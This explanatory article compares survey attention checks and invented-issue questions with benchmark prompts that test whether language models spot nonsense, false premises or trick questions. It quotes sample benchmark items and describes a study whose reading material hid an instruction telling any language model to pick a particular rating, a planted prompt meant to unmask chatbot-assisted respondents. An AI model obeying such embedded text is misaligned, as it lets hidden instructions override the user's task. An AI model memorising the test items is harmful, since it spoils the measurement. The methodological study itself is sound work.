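# What survey research on catch items teaches about testing language models with nonsense questions

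## What are catch items and nonsense prompts?

A catch item is a survey question meant to identify respondents who are not reading or who claim knowledge they lack. The researcher already knows how a careful and honest person would answer, so the reply gives information about the respondent rather than the topic. Psychologists and pollsters have used such items for decades. More recently, people who test language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) have started giving them questions that make no sense, or sensible questions that invite a wrong answer out of habit, and recording whether the model detects the problem.

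### Careless responding

Most catch items are a defence against careless responding, which means answering without paying enough attention to the question. According to Rettig and Blom's *Investigating Respondent Attention to Experimental Text Lengths*, a proper answer requires the respondent to understand the question, retrieve the relevant information from memory, form a judgment and pick the option that fits it. People who want to be finished do these steps half-heartedly, or glance at the question and pick an answer that looks reasonable. Survey researchers call this satisficing. In online questionnaires, respondents can even click an option without reading anything.

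The resulting answers can follow regular patterns. Ulitzsch, Pohl and colleagues (2021), in *A Response-Time-Based Latent Response Mixture Model*, describe respondents who choose the same option down the page, move diagonally across the answer grid, or alternate between the two ends of the scale. They warn that such answers can weaken or inflate the correlations a researcher finds.

Careless answers can weaken a correlation. If two traits correlate at 0.6 among attentive people, and one respondent in ten answers both scales at random with the same average and spread as everyone else, the correlation drops to 0.54. Careless answers can also inflate a correlation when their average differs from that of attentive answers. Suppose attentive people rate two rare, unrelated behaviours at about 1.5 on a five-point scale, with a standard deviation of 0.5. If one respondent in ten instead clicks around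 the middle and averages 3 on both, with the same spread, the two behaviours correlate at about 0.45 in the pooled data. This happens because the careless tenth scores high on both, and a larger sample does not correct it.

Besides using catch items, researchers look for inattentive respondents by checking response times or whether a person's answers are consistent with each other. *Learning to Pay Attention* (Triantafyllopoulos and Ipeirotis, 2026) checks consistency without adding any questions.

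### The kinds of catch item

An instructed-response item tells the respondent which option to choose. *Are Attention Check Questions a Threat to Scale Validity?* (Kung, Kwok and Brown, 2018) gives the example "please select four for this item", on a scale from 1 to 5. Anyone who reads the item can comply, but a person clicking at random will also comply one time in five. In one of their surveys, Kung and colleagues therefore used two such items on a seven-point scale, with two and six as the correct answers. A person clicking at random will pass both about one time in 49, and a person who chooses the same option for every item cannot pass both.

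A bogus item is a statement that every attentive person is expected to answer the same way, such as "All my friends are aliens", an example mentioned by Ulitzsch and colleagues. If any degree of disagreement counts as a pass, someone who clicks at random will pass nearly half the time. The item also works only if people take it literally.

An instructional manipulation check hides its instruction in a longer text. The example in Kung and colleagues appears to ask what facilities respondents have at work, but its last sentence tells them to type "I read the instructions" instead. Rettig and Blom put theirs into a question about a hypothetical German referendum on leaving the European Union. The text asked respondents to skip the question and click on the survey's logo, which normally does nothing, so nobody could pass by luck. The drawback is that many sensible people skip instructions they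 think they do not need, and may still answer the visible question well.

A newer variant of the catch item addresses language models as well as people. In *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024), a sentence buried in the reading material instructed people to give a rating of 6 and any language model to choose 1. The second instruction was presumably meant to expose respondents who had a chatbot answer for them.

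Foils are invented names or terms placed among real ones. A questionnaire might ask which of twelve novelists the respondent has heard of, when the researcher has made up two of them. Other questions ask for an opinion on an invented issue, such as whether the government should repeal the Public Affairs Act, which the researcher has made up.

Foils and invented issues detect false claims of knowledge rather than inattention. Someone can read all twelve names carefully and still tick a made-up novelist, because the name sounds familiar or because they want to seem well read (psychologists call this overclaiming). Someone else can pass by leaving the whole list blank without reading it. A habitual bluffer can easily select "four" when told to. So a good result on one type of item is poor evidence about the other.

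### Nonsense and trick prompts

People have complained about models answering nonsense since at least GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI. In *GPT-3 prompt for spotting nonsense questions*, the software developer Willison passed on one remedy, which was to tell the model to reply "yo be real" to nonsense questions. The simplest nonsense question is a category error, a question about a property that a thing cannot have, such as the weight of the colour red.

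Newer tests phrase the category error in professional language. In *What Do Models Still Suck At?*, Gostev (2026) reads out a question from BullshitBench, Gostev's own benchmark (a fixed set of questions for comparing models). The question is how much of the variation in a software team's release frequency comes from its code's indentation style and how much from the length of its variable names, after controlling for file size and the project's age. All the terms are real and the statistics sound respectable. The model passes if it tells the user that the question rests on a mistake (pushback).

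The survey item most like a nonsense prompt is the bogus item, because anyone who understands the words of either should see that something is badly wrong. But any adult can see what is wrong with having only aliens for friends, while seeing the problem with the indentation question takes some knowledge of programming. The indentation question also somewhat resembles a foil, because a model that answers as if it made sense is offering an analysis that the tester considers impossible.

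Nonexistent terms are much closer to their survey counterpart. For *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) made new words by joining pieces of real ones. They combined "enteric" and "macromolecule" into "entermolecule", then substituted it for "nuclear" in "nuclear chemistry". They searched more than three billion documents for each new term and discarded any they found. The remaining terms, such as "entermolecule chemistry", could be used unchanged as foils in a human survey. In some prompts, they ask whether the term exists, much like asking people which names on a list are novelists. In others, they ask when the term was first introduced, which assumes it exists, as a survey question about an invented issue does.

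A question can also have a false premise even when everything it mentions is real. *Mis-prompt* (2025) distinguishes questions that assume incorrect facts from questions that contain faulty reasoning. "In which year did Einstein win the Nobel Prize for relativity?" assumes an incorrect fact, since he won the prize for his work on the photoelectric effect. The closest match in surveys is again the invented issue, where respondents have to accept a false statement (that the law exists) to answer.

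*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) scores models on abstention, which means declining to give a definite answer. It groups false premises with other kinds of question that a model should decline, including questions with unknown answers and questions that leave out necessary details. Abstention is broader than pushback, since a model that replies "I am not sure which year" to the Einstein question has abstained but missed the mistake.

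Trick prompts are sensible questions worded so that the habitual answer is wrong. Tang (2026), in *BrainBench*, asks whether to walk or drive to return a rental car when the agency is just across the street. People usually walk such distances, but the car has to get there too. The question has a correct answer, so pushing back would be a mistake. It is most like an instructional manipulation check, in which the routine answer to the visible question is also wrong. The check states the reason in an instruction, but Tang's reader has to infer it from the question, and so could read every word and still get it wrong.

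Finally, some testers ask very easy questions over and over. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, show a model a picture and ask how many of the coffee mugs at the front have no steam rising from them. Each question has three close variants, and the model gets all four of them six times. The aim is to find out whether it succeeds every time. If a model answers *c* out of *n* attempts correctly, the chance that *k* attempts drawn from those *n* are all correct is

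C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. Consider a model that is right on five attempts out of six. Its ordinary accuracy is 83%, and any four of its attempts are certain to include a correct one. The chance that all four are correct is only 5/15, or one third.

Instructed-response items scattered through a questionnaire work in a similar way. Passing them takes almost no ability, and researchers are interested in the failures. Some surveys also repeat questions. *Psychometric Item Validation Using Virtual Respondents with Trait-Response Mediators* (2025) describes one that repeated a few earlier items only as an attention check.

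### How a test can go wrong

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. For a catch item, it depends on whether the people who fail really were careless, and for a nonsense prompt, on whether the models that pass really examine what users ask them. *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (Andersen and Dichas, 2026) repeats a warning from earlier work that a questionnaire designed for humans may measure something else when a model fills it in.

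Every test of this kind depends on an answer key, the tester's decision about which replies pass. When the key marks a careful respondent or a reasonable reply as a failure, the result is a false positive, an error in the test. For example, a person might read the line about aliens, take it as a joke about their odd friends, and agree.

A model makes a false objection when it pushes back against a question that makes sense. For example, *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a set of questions written mainly by linguists, includes a question that calls for a linguistic analysis of the sentence "precutatording aferts can be retrous". A model would be making a false objection if it replied that there is nothing to analyse because these words do not exist. "Aferts" looks like a plural noun and "retrous" like an adjective, and the sentence is ambiguous in the same way as "visiting relatives can be tiring",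 where either the relatives or the visit may be tiring. If a model explained this and a grader failed it for taking invented words seriously, the grader's decision would be a false positive.

Reactivity is a change in behaviour caused by the measurement itself. According to Kung and colleagues, catch items might cause it in surveys because respondents who notice one conclude that the researcher is checking up on them, and may then think more about the remaining questions. Careless respondents never notice the item, so any distortion affects only the careful ones, whose answers the researcher will keep.

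### People and models as test subjects

Survey researchers use catch items to exclude people. The survey with the repeated questions ended immediately for anyone who agreed that they could speak every language in the world fluently. More commonly, researchers let everyone finish, then exclude those who failed from the analysis. A model benchmark usually has nothing else to analyse, so the pass rate is the score. Arena, the model-comparison company that published a description of BullshitBench, ranks models by how often they clearly push back. Errors in the answer key therefore matter more in a benchmark, where they directly affect a model's published score, than in a survey, where they wrongly exclude some respondents.

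The division is not perfect, because Andersen and Dichas used attention checks to screen models the way surveys use them to screen people. They gave six models a Norwegian questionnaire about moral values, including its two attention-check items, and excluded any model that was less likely to pass them than the human respondents were.

Grading also differs, because a survey respondent ticks a box, while a model writes paragraphs and may flag a problem in the first sentence but answer anyway. BullshitBench uses three language models as judges, each of which classifies the reply as clear pushback, partial recognition or acceptance of the nonsense.

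People fail catch items when they get bored or tired, and many take online surveys for money and want to move on to the next one. A model does not tire or hurry for pay, and it cannot skip a paragraph as a person does, because it processes the whole prompt every time. *Architectural Vulnerability and Reliability Challenges in AI Text Annotation* (2025) nevertheless applies the idea of satisficing to both people and models, because both can produce answers that look sufficient without deep engagement. That seems fair as a description of the answers, but it leaves open what causes them in a model. The closest thing to effort in a model is "thinking", which is text that the model generates for itself before it replies. Researchers can set the level of thinking directly, which they cannot do with a respondent's effort, and Kelly and colleagues ran the same models at several levels.

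People also remember the previous question. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (2024) showed each person only one test statement so that nobody could learn from one to the next, while the models received every item separately and carried nothing over. Tang likewise sends each question on its own, ten times. A model tested this way cannot grow suspicious after the third odd question, as a person might, although it may still recognise a single prompt as a test from the wording. Because the model answers afresh each time, repeating a question also shows the tester how often the model fails. A survey cannot measure this, because a person who has seen the rental car question once will remember it.

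## How well do catch items find careless respondents?

Researchers usually don't know which respondents were careless, so they have to test catch items indirectly. They can instruct some people to answer carelessly and see whether the item identifies them, or check whether people who fail the item also answer very fast or contradict themselves. They can also remove everyone who failed and see whether the remaining data improve.

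Two figures describe how well a detector works. Sensitivity is the share of careless people that it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of careful people that it flags by mistake. They usually rise and fall together. For example, if a survey has three bogus items, flagging anyone who agrees with at least one will catch more careless people than flagging only those who agree with all three, but it will also wrongly flag more careful people. To compare detectors without choosing a cut-off, researchers often use the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen careless respondent gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen careful one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

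### Telling people to be careless

*Careless responding in questionnaire measures* (Goldammer, Annen and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which 359 Swiss army conscripts filled in a questionnaire, mostly about their platoon leader. One group answered everything carefully. The other two groups answered half of each scale carefully. For the other half, one of these groups chose any options they liked, and the other gave the opposite of their true answers.

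The questionnaire contained no catch items. Goldammer and colleagues instead compared seven indirect indices, which are statistical signs of carelessness computed from the ordinary answers. One of the best was personal reliability, which splits each scale in half and checks whether a person's scores on the two halves agree (AUC 0.94). Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a person's whole set of answers lies from the sample's usual pattern, did equally well. The length of the longest run of identical answers did no better than chance (0.44), and a measure of how little a person's answers vary did worse than chance (0.35). A common rule of thumb, which flags anyone who averages under two seconds per item, caught nobody, presumably because everyone had answered half of the items carefully.

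Denison and Wiernik (2022), in *Careless Response Processes are Heterogeneous*, objected that these instructions did not produce real carelessness, because a person has to read an item and work out an honest answer before reversing it. Both sets of instructions also made people's answers inconsistent, which left no long runs of the same answer for an index to detect. Real careless respondents do sometimes choose the same option for every item, and Denison and Wiernik cite an earlier dataset in which 3.5% of people did this.

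Response times in the original experiment support the first part of this objection. They separated careful people from random answerers fairly well (AUC 0.85), but the AUC dropped to 0.62 once people giving opposite answers were included, apparently because people take about as long to reverse an answer as to give their real one.

Denison and Wiernik suggested giving people a goal instead, such as finishing as fast as possible while still appearing careful. Goldammer, Stöckli and colleagues (2024), in *Careless responding detection revisited*, used such an instruction and this time included catch items. In two experiments, 357 and 341 conscripts watched a five-minute video of an actor posing as a candidate for promotion, then rated his personality on 60 items. Some answered carefully throughout, some were careless only in the last third, and some were careless from the start. The careless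 groups were told to finish the survey quickly without being caught.

Goldammer and colleagues scattered three bogus items among the 60: "I have been to every country in the world", "I have never brushed my teeth" and "I have never used a computer". They chose these items because, in earlier research, nobody who agreed with one could give a good reason for doing so. The table compares the share of careless conscripts that the three items caught with the share caught by combining all the indirect indices that had done better than chance. The cut-offs let each method flag either 5% or 1% of the careful group.

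| Careless group | Bogus items, 5% false positives | Combined indices, 5% | Bogus items, 1% | Combined indices, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, last third only | 35% | 69% | 6% | 46% |
| Experiment 1, throughout | 47% | 73% | 16% | 66% |
| Experiment 2, last third only | 12% | 51% | 5% | 25% |
| Experiment 2, throughout | 47% | 72% | 39% | 52% |

So at the 5% cut-off, more than half of the people who were careless from start to finish got past three bogus items. That is a poor result, but the experiment made the items easier to evade. Everyone knew it was about detecting careless responding, and the careless groups were trying to escape detection. Someone looking for bogus items can spot them easily and answer each one correctly with a single click. A bored person in an ordinary survey has less reason to look for them.

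Placement partly explains why the bogus items did poorly in the last-third groups. The items appeared in random order, so each bogus item had only a one-in-three chance of falling in the careless part. One would expect nearly 30% of these people to have seen all three bogus items while they were still answering carefully. The indirect indices do not have this problem because they use every answer.

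The combined indices would probably do somewhat worse in practice than in the table. Goldammer and colleagues fitted the weights to the same people they then classified, and a formula fitted to one group usually does worse on another. But several single indices, which needed no such weights, also beat the bogus items at finding people who were careless in the last third. In the first experiment, personal reliability had an AUC of 0.86 for that group, against 0.66 for the bogus items.

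Long runs of identical answers remained a weak sign of carelessness even with the better instruction. In the first experiment, they identified people who were careless throughout with an AUC of 0.64, and in the second they did no better than chance. This does not fully answer Denison and Wiernik, because a person who hopes not to be caught is unlikely to choose the same option sixty times.

Instructed-response items have done much better against people who answer at random. In *The Conscientious Responders Scale*, Marjanovic, Struthers and colleagues (2014) compared conscientious and random responders on items that each had one correct option out of seven. The scale classified more than 93% of people correctly, since random responders rarely pass several such items. The conscripts were harder to catch because they were not answering at random.

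### Careless people in ordinary surveys

Other methods avoid telling anyone to be careless. Denison and Wiernik propose warning some respondents that the researchers can detect carelessness and will withhold payment for it. If the warning works, a good detector should flag fewer people in the warned group, although nobody will know exactly how many careless people either group contained. Another method is to ask respondents whether they paid attention. Denison and Wiernik cite 2012 work by Meade and Craig in which one such question identified a high percentage of careless respondents. But a person who is not reading may answer this question at random too.

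Researchers can also compare one detector with another. Ertuna, Kaya-Uyanik and Gençaslan (2026) did this in *More than just noise*, using a paper questionnaire that 1,112 Turkish education students filled in during class. One of its 65 items told respondents to choose "neutral" on a five-point scale, but 126 students (11.3%) chose something else. Of these, 63 chose "agree", 59 chose "strongly agree" and only four disagreed.

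People who tick boxes at random would have disagreed about as often as they agreed, so random ticking cannot explain most of these failures. Ertuna and colleagues think the students tended to agree with statements without reading them. A few may have read the item and ticked "agree" to show they were willing to follow the instruction. If the item had asked for "agree" instead of "neutral", half of the students who failed would have passed with the same answer. As it was, anyone who ticked the middle of the scale all the way down would have passed.

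The students who failed the instructed item also looked careless in other ways. Their longest run of identical answers averaged 15 items, against 9 for those who passed, and their answers within a scale were about twice as inconsistent. Both differences exceeded one standard deviation. But the detectors were far from full agreement. Ertuna and colleagues also flagged everyone who was at least two standard deviations above average on either measure, which added 29 students who had passed the instructed item and brought the total to 155, or 13.9%.

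Removing the 126 students improved the internal consistency of the main scale, which measured awareness of sustainable development. Ertuna and colleagues calculated this with Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 when answers to related items go together. Alpha rose from 0.891 to 0.918 for the whole scale, from 0.697 to 0.770 for the economic items, and from 0.784 to 0.843 for the environmental items, but hardly changed for the social items.

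This seems to be because only the economic and environmental parts contained reverse-coded items, where agreeing means the opposite of what it means elsewhere. A student who agrees with everything contradicts himself on those items but looks consistent on the social ones. A higher alpha is therefore limited evidence that a catch item works. Removing people who agree with everything will raise alpha on a scale with reverse-coded items, even if some of them were reading and are just agreeable. On a scale without such items, alpha may not rise no matter how careless they were.

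Another analysis by Ertuna and colleagues suggests that many of the 126 students who failed were reading at least some of the time. Each item was related to the attitude it was supposed to measure about as strongly among these students as among those who passed. If the students who failed had ignored the content altogether, those relationships would probably have broken down. They mainly differed from the others in how readily they agreed. With only 126 people in the group, though, the comparison could easily have missed moderate differences.

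### How common is carelessness?

According to Ertuna and colleagues, published estimates of the share of careless respondents range from 3% to 46%, and the usual figure in research samples is 8% to 12%. Goldammer and colleagues advised researchers in 2020 to expect at least 10% to 15%. In their second study, an ordinary survey that didn't instruct participants to be careless, they classified 33% of participants as careless.

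Some of this variation is real. Long questionnaires and a lack of interest in the topic make people more careless, and warnings make them less so. Rates can differ even within one university faculty. In the Turkish survey, future special education teachers had about eight times the odds of failing the instructed item as future science teachers, although the plausible range is about 3 to 35 times.

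But much of it comes from the detection methods. Ertuna and colleagues mention an earlier study of Turkish students in which inconsistent answers to reverse-coded items flagged up to 20% of respondents, while questions asking students about their own carelessness were largely ineffective. The second finding is hard to reconcile with Meade and Craig's good result for the same kind of question.

The failure rate on a catch item is also not the same thing as the rate of carelessness, because it leaves out careless people who passed and includes careful people who failed. If *s* is the item's sensitivity, *f* its false-positive rate and *r* the share of people who failed, the share who were actually careless is

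*p* = (*r* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

In the Turkish survey, 11.3% of students failed the catch item. If the item catches 70% of careless students and flags 5% of careful ones, about 10% of the students were careless. If it catches only 47% and flags 1%, about 22% were careless. If it catches 70% but flags 10%, only about 2% were. Nobody knows the true rates for that item in that classroom, so the failure rate alone is weak evidence of how many students were careless.

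### How many of the flagged people are careless?

Researchers who exclude people need to know how many of those they exclude were really careless. Suppose 1,000 people take a survey and 100 of them are careless. An item that catches 70% of the careless and flags 5% of the careful will flag 70 careless people and 45 careful ones. That makes 115, of whom 61% are careless. More generally, the share of flags that are correct is

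*sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

The other 30 careless people stay in the sample, where they make up 3.4% of the remaining 885.

The 5% error rate applies to 900 careful people, while the 70% detection rate applies to only 100 careless ones. The share of correct flags therefore depends on how common carelessness is. If only 3% of respondents are careless, about 30% of the item's flags are correct. If 46% are careless, 92% of its flags are correct. An item that seems to work well on bored conscripts could flag mostly careful people in a survey of keen volunteers.

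The figures are worse with the sensitivities that Goldammer and colleagues measured in 2024. Three bogus items that catch 47% of careless people at a 5% false-positive rate would flag 92 of the 1,000 respondents, and only about half of those flagged would be careless. If the careless people stopped paying attention only towards the end, and the items caught 12% of them, about one flag in five would be correct. A stricter cut-off makes a larger share of the flags correct but misses more careless people. At a 1% false-positive rate in the first experiment, the three items caught 16% of people who were careless throughout. With 100 careless people among the 1,000, nearly two-thirds of the flags would then be correct, but 84 careless people would be missed.

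### Why several items are better than one

Whether adding more checks helps depends on how the researcher combines them. In their 2020 experiment, Goldammer and colleagues tested a rule that flagged anyone who failed at least one of five indirect indices. With each index set to flag 5% of careful people, the rule caught 96% of the careless but also flagged 21% of the careful, close to the 23% expected if the indices' errors were independent. Among 1,000 people, 100 of them careless, it would flag 285, and only about a third of those would be careless. With each index set to flag 1% of careful people, the rule caught 75% of the careless and flagged 4% of the careful, so about two-thirds of those flagged among the same 1,000 people would be careless.

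Requiring more than one failure works better if the items are reasonably independent. Suppose a survey has three items like the one in the first example, each catching 70% of the careless and flagging 5% of the careful, and the researcher flags only people who fail at least two. The chance of catching a careless person is then

3 × 0.7² × 0.3 + 0.7³ = 0.784,

and the same calculation for a careful person gives 0.7%. Out of 1,000 people, the rule would flag about 78 careless respondents and 6 or 7 careful ones, so 92% of the flags would be correct. It catches more careless people than a single item does and makes far fewer mistakes.

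Real catch items are not fully independent. Three instructed-response items whose correct answer is "neutral" would all miss a person who ticks the middle of every scale, and a person who takes one bogus item as a joke may well take the others as jokes too. This is a good reason to vary both the correct answer and the kind of item.

Catch items can also correlate too weakly to form a dependable score. The alphas for the three bogus items in the 2024 experiments imply average correlations of about 0.1 to 0.2 among careful conscripts. Low correlations are expected in this group, since nearly all of them should disagree with all three statements, which leaves little variation to correlate. Among conscripts who were careless throughout, the correlations were around 0.4. But among those who were careless only in the last third, they were about 0.15 in the first experiment and 0.03 in the second,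 so failing one bogus item barely predicted failing another. A researcher who used a single item would have flagged largely different people depending on the item chosen.

It also helps if the items differ in difficulty. Nearly all skimmers and careful readers will pass "please select four", so failing it suggests that a person was barely reading. An instruction hidden at the end of a long paragraph will catch skimmers, along with some careful people who saw no need to read that far. A survey with both items can separate people who fail both from people who fail only the hard one.

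Item response theory, the branch of statistics behind many school and aptitude tests, makes this more exact. In a common version, a person with attention level θ passes an item of difficulty *b* with probability

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*))),

where *a* is how sharply the item separates people above and below that level. The information that the item gives about the person is *a*²*P*(1 − *P*), which is greatest when the person has an even chance of passing. For someone with a 97% chance, an equally sharp item gives only about a ninth as much. Several items of the same difficulty measure one level of attention well and the others badly.

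Adding catch items takes up respondents' time and may annoy careful people or change how they answer. Ertuna and colleagues used only one, citing advice to include about one for every 50 to 100 questions, while Goldammer and colleagues put three among 60. In their review, *Dealing with Careless Responding in Survey Data*, Ward and Meade (2023) recommend different levels of screening for different studies.

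### A single trick prompt

A viral trick prompt, which people often treat as a test of whether a model pays attention, has all the weaknesses of a single catch item. It has one level of difficulty, so it cannot separate two models that both pass easily or both nearly always fail. The result may also depend on a quirk of the prompt's wording, much as the result of the Turkish survey depended on the correct answer being "neutral".

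Suppose model A answers 80% of all trick prompts correctly and model B answers 60%. If a tester picks one prompt at random and the models' mistakes are independent, A does better 32% of the time, B does better 12% of the time, and they tie the remaining 56%. With 50 prompts, B would score higher than A only about one time in a hundred. In practice, prompts that are hard for one model are often hard for others, so a single prompt would produce a tie more often than this.

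Repeating the same prompt, as Tang does, shows only how the model handles the rental car question, even after a thousand repetitions. To learn how it handles trick prompts in general, the tester needs different prompts, preferably ones that go wrong for different reasons. Close variants like those of Kelly and colleagues can show whether a failure depends on a detail of the question, but they still share the same basic idea.

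Viral prompts are also a biased sample. People tend to share a prompt because a well-known model got it wrong, and they rarely post similar questions it got right. A collection of these failures shows that the model can fail but not how often, just as a list of people who failed a catch item does not give the failure rate without the number who took the survey.

Testers of models could induce carelessness, as the survey researchers did, by reducing how much a model thinks before it answers and seeing which prompts it then starts to fail. A prompt on which the model does equally well with little thinking and with a lot probably doesn't measure anything that thinking provides. This is only roughly equivalent to telling conscripts to hurry, because a model that thinks less may fail a prompt that is simply difficult. The tester would also need to check whether performance falls by as much on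 ordinary questions of similar difficulty.

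## Why do people answer questions about things that do not exist?

Careful readers also give opinions on invented laws, so carelessness cannot be the whole explanation. Since the 1940s, researchers have asked adults about made-up laws and nationalities, and asked children questions that make no sense. The researchers' explanations for the answers suggest several reasons why a language model might answer a nonsense prompt.

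### Invented laws and nationalities

The American psychologist Eugene Hartley published one of the earliest experiments in 1946. He asked college students how close a relationship they would accept with members of various nationalities, races and religions, such as whether they would marry a member of the group or let one into the country. Hartley had invented three of the groups, including the "Pireneans" and the "Wallonians". Many students rated them anyway, and those who wanted more distance from real groups tended to want more distance from the invented ones too (the correlation was about 0.8). The names were imperfect, since a student could have been thinking of the Pyrenees or of the Walloons of Belgium.

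Later researchers mostly asked about laws. Bishop and colleagues asked people in the Cincinnati area about repealing the invented "1975 Public Affairs Act". Schuman and Presser asked a national sample of Americans about the Agricultural Trade Act and the Monetary Control Act, which were real but so obscure that hardly anyone could have had a view. Both groups published their results in 1980, and Smith reviewed them in *Nonattitudes* (1981).

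Sturgis and Smith (a different Smith) used the same two names in Britain, where neither bill existed, in *Fictitious issues revisited* (2010). Interviewers spoke to about ten people in each of 210 constituencies and asked each person how much they supported or opposed one of the two bills. A few years later, the pollster YouGov asked Americans online about the Public Affairs Act, as HuffPost's *Beware* describes. The table gives the share of people who took a side.

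| Survey | Respondents | No "don't know" option | "No opinion" or "unsure" offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bishop and colleagues | Cincinnati area | 33% | about 10% |
| Schuman and Presser | US national sample | 26% to 31% | 10% or less |
| Sturgis and Smith | Britain, 2006 | 15% and 11% | not tested |
| HuffPost | 334 US adults, 2013 | not tested | 15% |

These figures are all far below the 70% of the public who, according to an often-repeated story, had opinions on a "Metallic Metals Act". Schuman and Presser investigated the story and concluded it was apocryphal.

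### What a "don't know" option changes

Interviewers traditionally accept "don't know" but do not offer it. Kalton and Schuman (1982), in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, describe two ways to make that answer easier to give. The researcher can add "no opinion" to the list of answers, or first ask whether the person has an opinion on the subject.

Adding the option cut the number of opinions in Schuman and Presser's survey by about two-thirds. In another experiment by Bishop's group, which HuffPost mentions, the share with an opinion fell from 24% to 4% when people could say they had not thought much about the issue. Some of the people who switched may not have been bluffing. By offering the option, the researcher also lets people know that it is normal to have no opinion, and some may have given one only because they thought they had to answer.

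People also answer questions about real issues when they have no opinion or do not understand the question. Kalton and Schuman report that asking first whether people have an opinion typically raises the share of "don't knows" by 20 to 25 percentage points. They also describe a question that asked people what proportion of their evening viewing they spent on news programmes. Very few respondents knew what "proportion" meant, and only one in 246 knew how to work it out. Smith cites a survey of adults in an Illinois town in which between 14% and 47% of the people who could not define a term in a question still gave an opinion on the issue.

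The British figures are low partly because of how Sturgis and Smith scored the answers. They did not offer "don't know", but they did offer "neither support nor oppose", which between a fifth and a quarter of people chose. They did not count this as an opinion, because they thought many people chose it to express uncertainty without admitting ignorance. If they had counted it, roughly a third of people would have "answered", much as in the American surveys, which had no middle option.

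People who say "don't know" may not have noticed anything wrong. Someone who has never heard of the Public Affairs Act can sensibly give that answer without suspecting that a researcher made the act up, and survey researchers count it as a pass. BullshitBench gives full credit only for pushback, so comparing its pass rates with those from surveys would make people look better at spotting nonsense than they are.

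People sometimes answer "don't know" because they are torn between the alternatives, rather than because they lack knowledge. Smith cites a national survey on wind energy in which interviewers noted why people gave this answer, and indecision was the reason in 45% of cases.

### Do people answer at random?

The political scientist Philip Converse argued in the 1960s that many people have no real opinion on public issues and choose an answer more or less at random, to hide their ignorance or to give the interviewer what she wants. These answers can still favor one option over another. Kalton and Schuman describe an experiment in which 60% of people agreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime. When other people saw the same statement with the two causes swapped, only 43% disagreed. The two figures should have been about equal, so some people seem to agree with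 whatever the statement says.

Random answering with a bias towards support could explain why twice as many British respondents supported the Monetary Control Bill as opposed it. But it does not easily explain why Labour supporters were significantly more likely than other people to favour the Agricultural Trade Bill, since random answers should not differ by party. Sturgis and Smith suspect that respondents took the bill to be about aid and debt in poor countries, a prominent issue at the time on which the left had a clear position.

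Smith lists three other reasons why someone might answer. They might confuse the invented law with a real one, which seems rare. They might work out a meaning from the name and their general outlook. Or they might have no idea what the question is about and choose an answer to avoid saying so. The last reason is closest to Converse's coin flip, but people can also feel pressure to answer when they have some idea of what the law might be.

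### Pressure to appear informed

The best evidence that people feel pressure to answer is that so many stop answering when the question includes a "no opinion" option. Education also matters less with that option. On difficult but real questions, less educated people usually say "don't know" more often than others. On the invented and obscure laws they said it less often, but Smith's *Educated Don't Knows* found that this difference disappeared when the question included a "no opinion" option, as one would expect if less educated people were more anxious to hide what they took to be their own ignorance.

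In Britain, education made no difference, but interest in politics did. Sturgis and Smith found that people who said they were interested were more likely to give an opinion, while people who did well on a short political quiz were less likely to. For the Agricultural Trade Bill, each step up the interest scale multiplied the odds of answering by about 2.5, which would raise a 10% chance to 22%. The effect was stronger when people had rated their interest just before hearing about the bill. People who have just said they follow politics closely may find it awkward to have nothing to say about a bill.

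The researchers expected people to be embarrassed. Interviewers told respondents who said "don't know" that the bill did not exist, but did not tell those who had given an opinion on it.

But pressure from an interviewer cannot explain every answer. YouGov's American respondents answered on a screen, without an interviewer, and could click "unsure", yet 15% took a side. *Should the Public Affairs Act 1975 be repealed?* (Jones) reports a British YouGov poll on the same invented act in which 18% took a side, with 9% for repeal and 9% against. Even when pressure explains why people answer, it does not explain why they choose one side over the other.

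### Applying a general attitude to a new name

Hartley's students probably knew nothing about Pireneans, but they could answer based on how they felt about foreigners. Schuman and Presser's respondents could likewise judge an unfamiliar law by their general views. Smith suggests that a person who supported programmes to curb inflation would assume that the Monetary Control Act was one, and so support it. The reasoning is valid, but the assumption is false because the act was about bank regulation.

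When a question names a politician, respondents can use that name as a clue instead of the act's title. When YouGov told respondents that President Obama wanted to repeal the Public Affairs Act, 39% of Republicans disagreed with him, against 3% of Democrats. When it attributed the same proposal to Republicans in Congress, 28% of Democrats disagreed, against 4% of Republicans. These respondents had no opinion of the act, so they relied on their opinion of Obama or of Republicans in Congress, which was the only relevant thing they knew.

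### Assuming that the question makes sense

All this depends on people believing that the law exists. *Judgement in a social context* (Schwarz, 1993) explains why they would. In ordinary conversation, people expect each other to be truthful, relevant and clear, expectations that the philosopher Paul Grice set out as maxims. When a remark is puzzling, they look for the meaning the speaker probably had in mind. Respondents bring these expectations to a survey, where they need them even more because they cannot discuss what the question means. If they ask the interviewer to explain a term, the interviewer may have been trained to reply "whatever it means to you".

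A researcher who asks about an invented law breaks the rules of conversation that the respondent is relying on. On this view, the respondent has made a sensible inference about an uncooperative speaker, and the mistake is weak evidence of their judgement in other settings.

In *Semantic and pragmatic aspects of context effects in social and psychological research*, Strack, Schwarz and Wänke (1991) asked 123 German university students whether they favoured the introduction of an "educational contribution". They did not specify who would pay it to whom. Some of the students had just estimated how much students pay in tuition fees in the United States, and others had estimated how much financial support the Swedish government gives students. Those who had estimated Swedish support were more favourable to the contribution, apparently because they expected to receive it and the others expected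 to pay it.

A general attitude alone cannot explain this result. Both groups presumably liked receiving money and disliked paying it, and both read the same name. Their answers differed because of the preceding question, which they treated as a clue to what the researcher meant.

*Beware* contains some evidence that looks less favourable to this account. YouGov also asked respondents what the Public Affairs Act was about, and 64% were unsure. Another 20% rejected all the suggested answers, while 11% thought it was meant to reduce lavish fundraisers and 3% thought it banned extramarital affairs by members of Congress. But YouGov put this question to everyone, including the many who had given no opinion on the act, so the results do not show how many of those who took a side had a meaning in mind.

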